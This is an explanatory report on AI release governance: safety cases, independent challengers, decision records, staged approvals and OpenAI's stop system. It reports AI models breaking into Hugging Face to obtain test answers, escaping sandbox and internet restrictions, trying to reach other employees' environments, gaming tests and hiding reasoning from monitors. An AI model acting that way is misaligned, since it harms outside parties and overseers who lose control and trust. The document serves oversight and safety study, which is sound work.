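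The second part, the operational guidelines, covers how people review the safety case. The most useful guideline requires a different team member to write a dissent report. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, this person looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Auditors need enough access to check that the case is valid. The developer also needs a plan to immediately pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the case.

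The third part covers investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI wants researchers to look for the root cause, for instance by removing parts of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears. It also wants developers to notify affected outsiders quickly and publish the findings once the investigation is over.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. This is reasonable, because an aircraft's designers know what each part is for and often have long records of how similar parts fail, while a new model may have abilities nobody has tested. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

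The guidelines are mostly a list of good practices, and a developer could follow all of them without explaining why they are enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi expects them to be a large improvement if OpenAI fully implements them, but doubts they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on lists of risks, which cover only the risks their writers can imagine.

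### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports cover its models as a group. The current rules are in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026. No later version appears to have been published by early December.

Each report must cover at least four threats: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It must contain:

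- how Anthropic chose the threats, and its evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour;
- the safeguards in place and how well they work;
- the risk that remains from each threat, the overall risk, and whether and why the benefits justify it;
- plans for monitoring and reducing the risks;
- notable departures from the safeguards described in the last report, including temporary ones, and what they meant for the risk;
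- a review of decisions since the last report to deploy certain riskier models internally.

The requirement to report departures is valuable because it forces Anthropic to revisit its old assumptions. Cyberattacks are notably missing from the core threats. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

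A report is due every three to six months, rather than with each release, and describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish the analysis, so staff may be using the model before outsiders see any argument for its safety.

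Anthropic's policy allows it to redact a public report for reasons such as complying with the law, protecting intellectual property, withholding dangerous information and protecting privacy. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text. If the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions prevent readers from meaningfully judging whether the report's conclusions are right, an outside reviewer must see the redacted material.

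Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a good example of an argument built from claims. It makes eight claims about misalignment, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that unknown severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that Anthropic has considered enough routes to harm. To explain how the claims combine, the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* divides the risk by type of misalignment and treats each type as a product of three probabilities. It identifies the claim about covert abilities as the most important. Anthropic acknowledges that it may have underestimated those abilities and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. These limitations are close to defeaters, though a defeater is more useful if the developer also says how it would detect the problem and respond.

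*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the outside evaluator METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

### Cases written to justify a decision

A serious objection to all these documents is that developers write them to defend decisions they have already made. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway"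 because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, the contractor that did most of the work, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Because the aircraft was already in service, nobody was really using the case to decide whether it should fly.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format itself encourages confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Engineers usually already believe in what they have built, so a safety analyst adds more by trying to show that it is unsafe. Leveson also found very little careful research on whether safety cases work.

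Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases" and make them short and easy to understand, whereas Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages. But Leveson's objection probably applies more strongly to frontier developers, because their staff write the case for a product their employer wants to sell. The error in Anthropic's February verdict favoured the company. An ordinary oversight would explain that as well as bias would, but someone assigned to attack the argument would have been more likely to ask whether the classifiers were on.

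The developer should give the opposing case to a separate author, with the same access to evidence and enough time to use it. Clymer and colleagues recommended a similar "risk case" for reviewers to read beside the safety case. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible version, although a colleague who depends on the same managers for promotion may hold back. The decision owner should receive the dissent in full, including any points the two authors couldn't settle. Anthropic released its 2025 pilot report with two reviews and said that it did not endorse every concern in them. Its August 2026 report also includes a review by Claude, which takes little effort to produce and may catch errors, but is a poor substitute for an independent opponent when the report is about Claude models.

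Each defeater also needs an owner and must be specific enough for that person to check. "The monitor might not work as expected" is too vague. For the coding agent, the owner could compare the number of tasks run each day with the number the monitor read, and suspend the trial if they differ. That check would have found the unmonitored overnight jobs on the first day.

Both documents should be finished before the decision owner decides, and the developer should keep dated copies of exactly what that person read. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether an argument influenced the decision or was added afterwards. In an emergency, such as a security flaw that only a new model can fix, the developer may have to act on an incomplete case. It should then record which sub-claims lacked evidence, set a date for finishing them, and keep that record after the gaps are filled.

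## Who decides and who can stop a release

A safety case and a written dissent affect a release only if they reach somebody with the power to refuse it. It can be hard to tell who that is, because the same executives may commission the tests, hear the objections, approve the launch and answer for the revenue. A developer should separate four roles:

- The evidence team runs the tests and writes the safety case.
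- The challenger looks for reasons why the case is wrong, and says whether they would refuse the release.
- The decision owner approves or refuses it.
- The overruler, usually a board or one of its committees, can reverse that decision.

Large developers have plenty of people in the first role. About 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, in teams for evaluations, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations, according to trial testimony reported by Lopatto and Field (2026). The other three roles need far fewer people, and companies tend to define them less clearly.

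Overruling a refusal is riskier than overruling an approval, because a release wrongly forced through may do permanent harm, whereas the company loses some time and money if the board wrongly stops one. The board should therefore be free to stop a release on its own judgement, but anyone who overturns a refusal should have to give written reasons.

A developer also has to decide how many people can block a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before a rocket launch, each station answers "go" or "no-go", and a single no-go holds the launch. Suppose four reviewers each miss 30% of unsafe releases and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones. If any of them can block a release and their errors are independent, fewer than 1% of unsafe releases get past all four, but the reviewers also block 34% of the safe ones. In practice, reviewers read the same evidence and share some mistakes, so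 more unsafe releases would get through and fewer safe ones would be blocked.

One reasonable compromise is to let any challenger delay a release for a few days, during which the decision owner must answer the objection in writing. If the challenger still objects, the release needs the overruler's approval.

### What makes a challenger independent

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing independence by asking who can fire the challenger and who pays the challenger's pension. They also describe how NASA checks software whose failure could endanger astronauts. NASA uses a separate team with its own managers and budget, because independence in only one of these respects is not enough.

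- Reporting line: the challenger reports to someone who is not responsible for the launch, and the launch's managers cannot remove or reassign the challenger.
- Budget: the challenger can pay for an extra test without asking the product team, which also cannot cut the money midway through a review.
- Pay: bonuses and promotion do not depend on the release going ahead. Shares are harder to deal with, since anyone who owns part of the company may profit from a successful launch. The developer could pay challengers more in cash and less in shares.
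- Access: the challenger sees the raw results, logs and release candidate early enough to use them. A summary written by the evidence team leaves out whatever that team overlooked.
- Protection from retaliation: on a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the whole factory, and nobody may punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also keep challengers' names out of public summaries, so that junior staff can object safely.

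Few internal challengers will fully meet all five conditions. Access and the reporting line are probably the most urgent, because a challenger can't identify problems without access and may choose not to raise them if their boss is the launch manager.

### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

The strongest precedent is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Foam from the fuel tank struck its left wing during launch on January 16, 2003, and the shuttle broke apart during re-entry on February 1, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that August that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

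The board traced the schedule pressure to February 19, 2004, the date by which NASA was determined to launch a key section of the International Space Station. Managers received a screen saver that counted down to it. In October 2002, another shuttle had lost foam from the same part of the tank. NASA kept flying, and the deadline for analysing the problem slipped until after Columbia's launch.

While the shuttle Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get images of its damaged wing, but managers did not obtain them. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The manager who chaired the mission's management meetings was also due to help run the next launch, and serious damage to Columbia would have delayed it.

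The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior specialists. It changed this arrangement within about two years and now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Their staff work alongside the programme teams but have their own funding and chain of command. If they disagree with a programme manager, they can take the dispute up that chain, as far as the head of the agency.

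The arrangement faced a public test in June 2006, when NASA reviewed whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared "no-go" because foam could still break away from parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely.

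Griffin was responsible for the schedule as well as safety, so the final decision was less independent than the investigators' proposal might suggest. Still, he knew about the objections, and everyone knew who had overruled them and why. Before the Challenger launch in 1986, by contrast, the people who made the final decision never heard the engineers' objections.

The shuttle's later safety record is weak evidence of whether the reform worked. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but it had lost two shuttles in the previous 113 flights. At that rate, it had about a two in three chance of completing 22 flights safely. Any improvement could also have come from NASA's redesign of parts of the tank and its new inspections of shuttles in orbit. The Discovery review is better evidence, though it is only one case, because senior staff formally objected to a launch that their agency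 badly wanted.

### OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a challenger, can only advise. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, it can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. The chief executive or a designee then decides and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster" and that leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, so a member who objects too often could be replaced within a year.

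The board can stop a release. The framework allows it to reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that OpenAI had already announced that this committee could delay releases until they met safety criteria. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, the company's 2025 agreements with two state attorneys general strengthened this oversight. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, and directors must consider only OpenAI's mission in safety decisions, not the interests of stockholders.

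The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally requested two delays, that its requests for more information had caused others, and that it had met no resistance. His testimony is much better evidence of the committee's power than a clause in a policy, although the public knows little about when or why the committee intervened.

Not For Private Gain questions whether the committee has the capacity to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have dedicated staff. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the board of the company it oversees. The agreements required OpenAI to appoint a second such director by late October. Two recently appointed directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

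OpenAI's rewrite of the framework may change these rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the rewrite on August 18, but it is unclear whether the new version had appeared by early December. The framework OpenAI published in May to comply with the law refers readers to the April 2025 text for details on who decides deployments. In November, OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. If this review is optional, the group is weaker than it was in 2025, when it was supposed to review every deployment the framework covered.

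OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell who made a release decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, on why the model fell short, but attributes the decision to the company. The refusal was probably right, but outsiders can't tell whether the advisory group recommended it, whether the chief executive needed persuading, or whether the board was involved.

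### Anthropic

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to carry out the company's safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to approve any deployment plans that follow. Anthropic does not say what happens if the two disagree. If a release needs approval from both, the officer has a veto, and Anthropic should state this in the policy.

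The officer's job combines several of the four roles. The same person interprets the policy, oversees its resources, reviews major contracts, receives reports of violations and approves deployments. It's difficult for the officer to challenge a deployment decision properly when they also have to make it.

The chief executive and the officer approve the report, then promptly tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about their decision. Neither body has to approve it unless the case relies heavily on marginal risk. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and to veto Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026). The Trust's greatest power is to select some of the company's directors. That could change how Anthropic behaves over several years, but it is of little use for stopping a launch planned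 for next week.

Anthropic's protection for dissenters is more detailed. Staff can report violations anonymously, and at least one executive who receives reports does not work for the officer. Staff must be able to send complaints about the officer to a board member. The company promises to protect people from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. It has also added a way for employees to ask informally whether something breaks the policy. These protections help worried employees be heard, but they don't give anyone the power to hold a release.

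### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The most useful comparison of the other large developers is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in which Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined the frameworks that 12 companies had published. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. The last four rows of the table rely on their reading of the 2025 documents, and practice inside the companies may differ.

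| Developer | Can only advise | Decides | Can stop or reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | The board, including its safety committee |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if the case relies heavily on marginal risk; otherwise no stated veto |
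| Google DeepMind | Outside experts, if consulted | Not clearly identified | No clear board role |
| Meta | Outside experts, "where relevant" | A leadership team | No clear board role |
| Microsoft | Not clearly identified | Designated senior executives | No clear board role |
| xAI | Outside experts, if consulted | Not clearly identified | The company "may" shut a system down; no clear board role |

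Any company's board can replace its chief executive, so the last column understates what directors could do in a crisis. But a director who learns of a problem two days before a launch needs a procedure for stopping the launch, and the last four frameworks apparently don't provide one.

Nobody outside these companies seems to have the power to stop a release under the companies' own arrangements. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked for such a person in October 2026 and found none. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI has since agreed to admit four outside assessors, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The assessors' job, however, is to investigate and report.

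### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention a practice, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

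| Developer | Overall | Governance | Risk owners | Go/no-go rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 25% or less | 75% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 25% or less | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 25% or less | 50% or more |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 25% | 10% |

Of the other six, G42 scored 24% overall, Amazon 18%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

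Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for their go/no-go rules for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model. Only Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic scored above 25% for risk owners, the people responsible for managing particular risks. Seven companies scored 10% or less for having anyone whose job is to challenge management.

AI companies could fix many of their governance weaknesses by copying each other. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, OpenAI has an advisory group and a board committee with real powers, and Anthropic has a dedicated officer, but no company has all of these.

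The scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score applies to a policy it replaced in February 2026. I'd trust the large gaps, such as the near absence of challengers, far more than the one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI.

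### A one-page decision record

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision. A committee can discuss the release, but one person signs off on it. They also want the decision recorded before anyone acts on it. The record should include who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards.

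The example below continues the invented case of the coding agent, whose developer would accept at most a 5% chance that the agent would destroy customer data during a trial.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Give release candidate 7 to 12 business customers for a trial of up to 100,000 tasks |
| Evidence | The safety case puts the chance of a permanent data loss at 4.9%. It does not cover faulty scripts that customers approve and run themselves |
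| Dissent | The challenger would refuse, because nobody has confirmed that the monitor reads overnight tasks |
| Answer to the dissent | Accepted. No overnight tasks until server logs prove that the monitor reads them all |
| Decision owner | One name and job title, with the date and time of signing |
| Conditions | The trial ends after 100,000 tasks or 60 days. Staff compare tasks run with tasks monitored every day, and suspend the trial if the numbers differ |
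| How to reverse it | The engineer on call can cut off access within ten minutes without asking permission. Staff last rehearsed this two days before approval. Cutting off access will not restore data already destroyed |
| Outcome | Completed after the trial |

The answer to the dissent is the most important entry. The decision owner has to either accept the objection and change something or explain why the release should go ahead anyway; writing "noted" is not enough. The challenger should see the answer before the owner signs, in case the answer rests on a misunderstanding.

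### How the record can fail

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the joint OpenAI-Microsoft Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed. When the *New York Times* reported the story in 2024, Microsoft at first denied it. The company then acknowledged small tests with an early version of GPT-4, which the board had not reviewed beforehand but approved later.

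A one-page form would not have prevented this, because Microsoft could run the model without one. Access to the model has to depend on approval. The developer can set up its servers so that a candidate reaches new users only with a valid approval number, and write the same condition into contracts with partners that hold copies of the model.

Late approval is also a problem because refusing it may mean withdrawing a model that people already use. A form completed late could look the same as one completed on time, so the system should date every entry automatically and keep earlier versions.

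A dispute over GPT-4 Turbo also shows what a record can settle. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and its leaders. His lawyer contended that Sam Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, Piedmont Exedra reported. A governance expert testified that no board could accept this if it was true. The judge later dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so the contention is not established. A dated record would have contained either the review or a signed explanation of why the model was exempt.

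The record can also cover too few decisions. One example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's responders had already linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27, but advised that stopping it "was not required". A form used only for releases would have missed that decision. Decisions to continue a risky test after a warning also need an owner.

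Naming an owner can make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing very sick patients. They would judge the owner on whether the decision was sound at the time, including whether the owner disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing. A reasonable decision that turns out badly should not end a career. But a record with no possible consequences is useless, because the owner has little reason to read the objections.

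### Separate reviewers and safety staff in product teams

One objection to separate gatekeepers is that their reviews become a formality. They see the model late, know it less well than the people who built it, and learn to ask only for what the form requires. Safety staff inside a product team can change the design while it is still easy to change.

The objection has some merit. Researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during internal testing, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi. An outside reviewer with a checklist might not have understood the trade-off Jain described between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up too easily.

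People who notice a problem can't always stop the release. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 despite some testers' doubts. Campbell testified that the company became more product-focused over time. She left in 2024 after it disbanded her team. According to Lopatto and Field, Kolter said that other teams had taken over some of the disbanded teams' research. Moving safety staff into other teams may well improve daily work, but it can leave nobody with the time or standing to oppose a launch.

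NASA's later design suggests that reviewers can know a project well and still be independent of its manager. Its engineers work beside the programme teams, so they know the hardware, but the programme manager does not control their funding or their route of appeal. An AI developer could likewise place the people who may challenge a release in product teams from the start of a project, while a separate manager sets their pay and assignments.

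A developer can check whether its reviewers are approving releases without scrutiny by counting how many decisions changed after a reviewer challenged them. Suppose at least one release in ten has a problem that a competent reviewer should catch. The chance that 40 independent releases contain no such problem is then at most 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so a reviewer who has never changed a decision in 40 reviews is probably not looking hard enough. The count shouldn't become a target, because reviewers would start inventing objections. A better check is to occasionally submit a flawed safety case without warning and see whether the reviewer rejects it.

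## Separate approvals for internal, limited and general release

A model can harm people outside the company before anyone decides whether to release it, and a single approval just before public release can't prevent that. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and datasets. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, these were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards and a more capable, unreleased model. They broke in to get the answers to a test of their cyber abilities. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the attack involved compromised accounts on four services. California has since sued OpenAI.

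The public had no access to these versions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now helps develop standards for controlling AI, told Transformer that it was as if a new aeroplane had crashed on a test flight and hit people who weren't even passengers. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar behaviour in internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

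Many safety rules start at deployment. OpenAI's April 2025 framework made safeguards against severe harm mandatory during development only for models at its Critical level. Under a rule like that, a model one level lower could be capable of attacking a real company and still be tested without prior approval.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI now assesses at each of three stages whether its protections, taken together, are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. The last column of the table gives a narrower version of this question for each stage. The description of internal access comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November document.

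| Stage | What the model can reach | Protections that matter most | What reviewers should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes, with no live internet during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring | Could the model get out, and would anyone notice in time? |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet, Slack, company code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring | Does the model respect its limits when it could leak or damage something valuable? |
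| External deployment | Users' own tasks, data and computers | Alignment, system-level controls and defences against misuse | Do the safeguards hold against people trying to defeat them? |

In the research stage, OpenAI does not yet rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it restricts what the model can access. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These tests are more informative than checking the sandbox against a list, but they find only the weaknesses that those models can discover and do not hide.

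At the second gate, the model gets access to much of what it could damage. This gate is probably more important than the public one for preventing harm that the model causes on its own initiative. OpenAI monitors all internal use of frontier models with tools, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

GPT-6 Astra passed through these stages unevenly. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI paused internal work on the model on August 7 until that work could meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyber abilities. OpenAI planned a broad release, but Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted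 testers would initially get the strongest of those abilities.

### The September pause

On September 20, a research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot, the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's admission that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

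OpenAI apparently already had a rule for this situation. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that its safety, security and research teams were expected to pause an activity if they could not conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. In September the alert was correct, and the run lasted about five times the 30-minute limit. When several teams are expected to act, each can wait for the others. It would be safer to make stopping the default and let one named person decide whether the run may continue.

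OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume work after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial testing, and would replace the model involved with a fresh training run. Training restarted on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The suspension was the company's second pause in three months. In August it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

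### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI announced a central stop system, which it describes in *Control Room*. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job a researcher starts gets an identification number. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. Whenever a job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the number and refuses the request if a person or a monitoring system has cancelled it. A cancellation can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests.

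The design avoids repeating the September failure because it doesn't rely on each research job to shut itself down. If Control Room stops working, all model output is blocked. The Insider reported that this already applied to frontier research and would extend to other research within days.

The 35 seconds start only after a person decides to stop the job or an automated monitor triggers the stop. In September, the human steps took most of the time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job. Those figures would help a reviewer judge whether staff are likely to trust an alert.

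OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reported. The replay was a fairly easy test, since OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after the incident and knew what it had to catch. Still, it suggests that an ordinary human response would have been fast enough if the alert had existed and somebody had acted on it.

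### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic also reviews models before broad internal use, as it did for 24 hours with Claude Mythos Preview, but it explains its decisions mainly through periodic risk reports. Its August report disclosed an unreleased "Model 2". Staff used it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains for research and had no plans to release it, so a developer that reviewed models only before public release would never have reviewed it.

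While OpenAI was slowing Astra down, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in that report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Fortune (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations in the summer after their models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic has since temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, Exame (2026) reports.

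Anthropic's report gave outsiders more information about a specific internal model than OpenAI usually provides, but OpenAI's stages make it clearer when someone has to give approval. A developer could easily adopt both practices.

### Approval with conditions

An approval can allow some uses of a model and refuse the rest. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company let a small number of staff use under monitoring. In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, but it got around its restrictions and posted them on GitHub, following the contest's rules.

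OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that can pause a session. The monitor examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless even when the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The company then replayed a small set of the earlier tasks and restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

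The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity, which seems generous. In one case the model tried to enter other employees' computing environments without a good reason. In another, only a timeout stopped a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill. Reviewers should rate what a model tried to do as well as the damage it caused.

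A rollback stops a model from taking further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries cite it. A conditional approval therefore has to limit what the model can do in the time before anyone reacts.

Starting with vetted users helps because the developer knows who they are and can contact them quickly. They are also less likely than the public to attack the safeguards, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence about misuse. The developer can cap the number of users, tasks and tools, or keep the riskiest abilities for approved organisations. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos to approved organisations and Fable, which has stronger safeguards, to everyone.

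Before the trial, the developer should choose its triggers, the events or numbers that require a response. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a response plan that pairs triggers with a playbook giving each person's role, so that staff don't have to work out who does what during an incident. The developer should also rehearse the rollback, because switching off the new version is of limited use if the old one no longer runs or customers' tools no longer work with it.

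A change to the model or its tools, or a large increase in use, should start a new review. Under its European commitments, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

### A worked example

The developer of the hypothetical coding agent first lets 50 engineers use it on copies of company data. The developer then starts the 60-day customer trial of 100,000 tasks, for which the estimate in the safety case was 5 permanent data losses per 10 million tasks. The decision owner approves these triggers.

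| What staff observe | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at a destructive action | 20 or more in a block of 10,000 tasks | Pause the trial and investigate |
| Alert from the monitor | Nobody has shown it to be false within 30 minutes | Stop the job |
| Tasks the monitor did not read | Any | Pause the trial until the monitor covers every task |
| Escape from the sandbox | One | Pause the trial; a second escape ends it |
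| Permanent data loss | One | End the trial, return to the old version and tell the customer |
| Change to the model, tools or safeguards | Any beyond the approved list | New review before the change goes live |

The safety case was based on attempts in at most 0.1% of tasks, or 10 in each block of 10,000. If the true rate is 0.1% and the attempts are independent, a block has about a 0.35% chance of reaching the trigger of 20. Over ten blocks, the chance of a false alarm is roughly 3%. If the true rate is three times as high, the first block has a 98% chance of reaching the trigger. If it is only twice as high, the chance is about half, so the developer could miss a moderate increase for a while.

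Escapes need a stricter trigger because they can be irreversible. The safety case allows for an average of 0.5 escapes during the trial, so even if its assumptions are right, there is a 39% chance of at least one escape and a 9% chance of two or more. One escape therefore doesn't prove the safety case wrong, but the developer should find out how it happened before risking another.

The cap also limits harm while people respond. Suppose an alert takes 30 minutes, the decision takes another 30 and cutting off access takes 10. In those 70 minutes, the agent would start about 80 tasks at the trial's average pace, or about 16,000 at a pace of 10 million tasks a month.

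Because of that difference in scale, the trial's approval can't simply carry over to general release. With the same agent and safeguards, the developer should expect about five permanent data losses a month at 10 million tasks. Even a trial of 100,000 tasks without a loss would provide little reassurance, because the 95% upper bound would still be about 300 losses per 10 million tasks, 60 times the safety case's estimate. The reviewers would need stronger safeguards, such as automatic backups that the agent can't reach, or a decision owner willing to accept the expected losses openly.

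### Keeping strong models internal

Citing more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, they worried mainly that training by reward can teach models to game their tests and bypass guardrails, and that the models increasingly hide their reasoning, sometimes behind explanations meant to satisfy human monitors.

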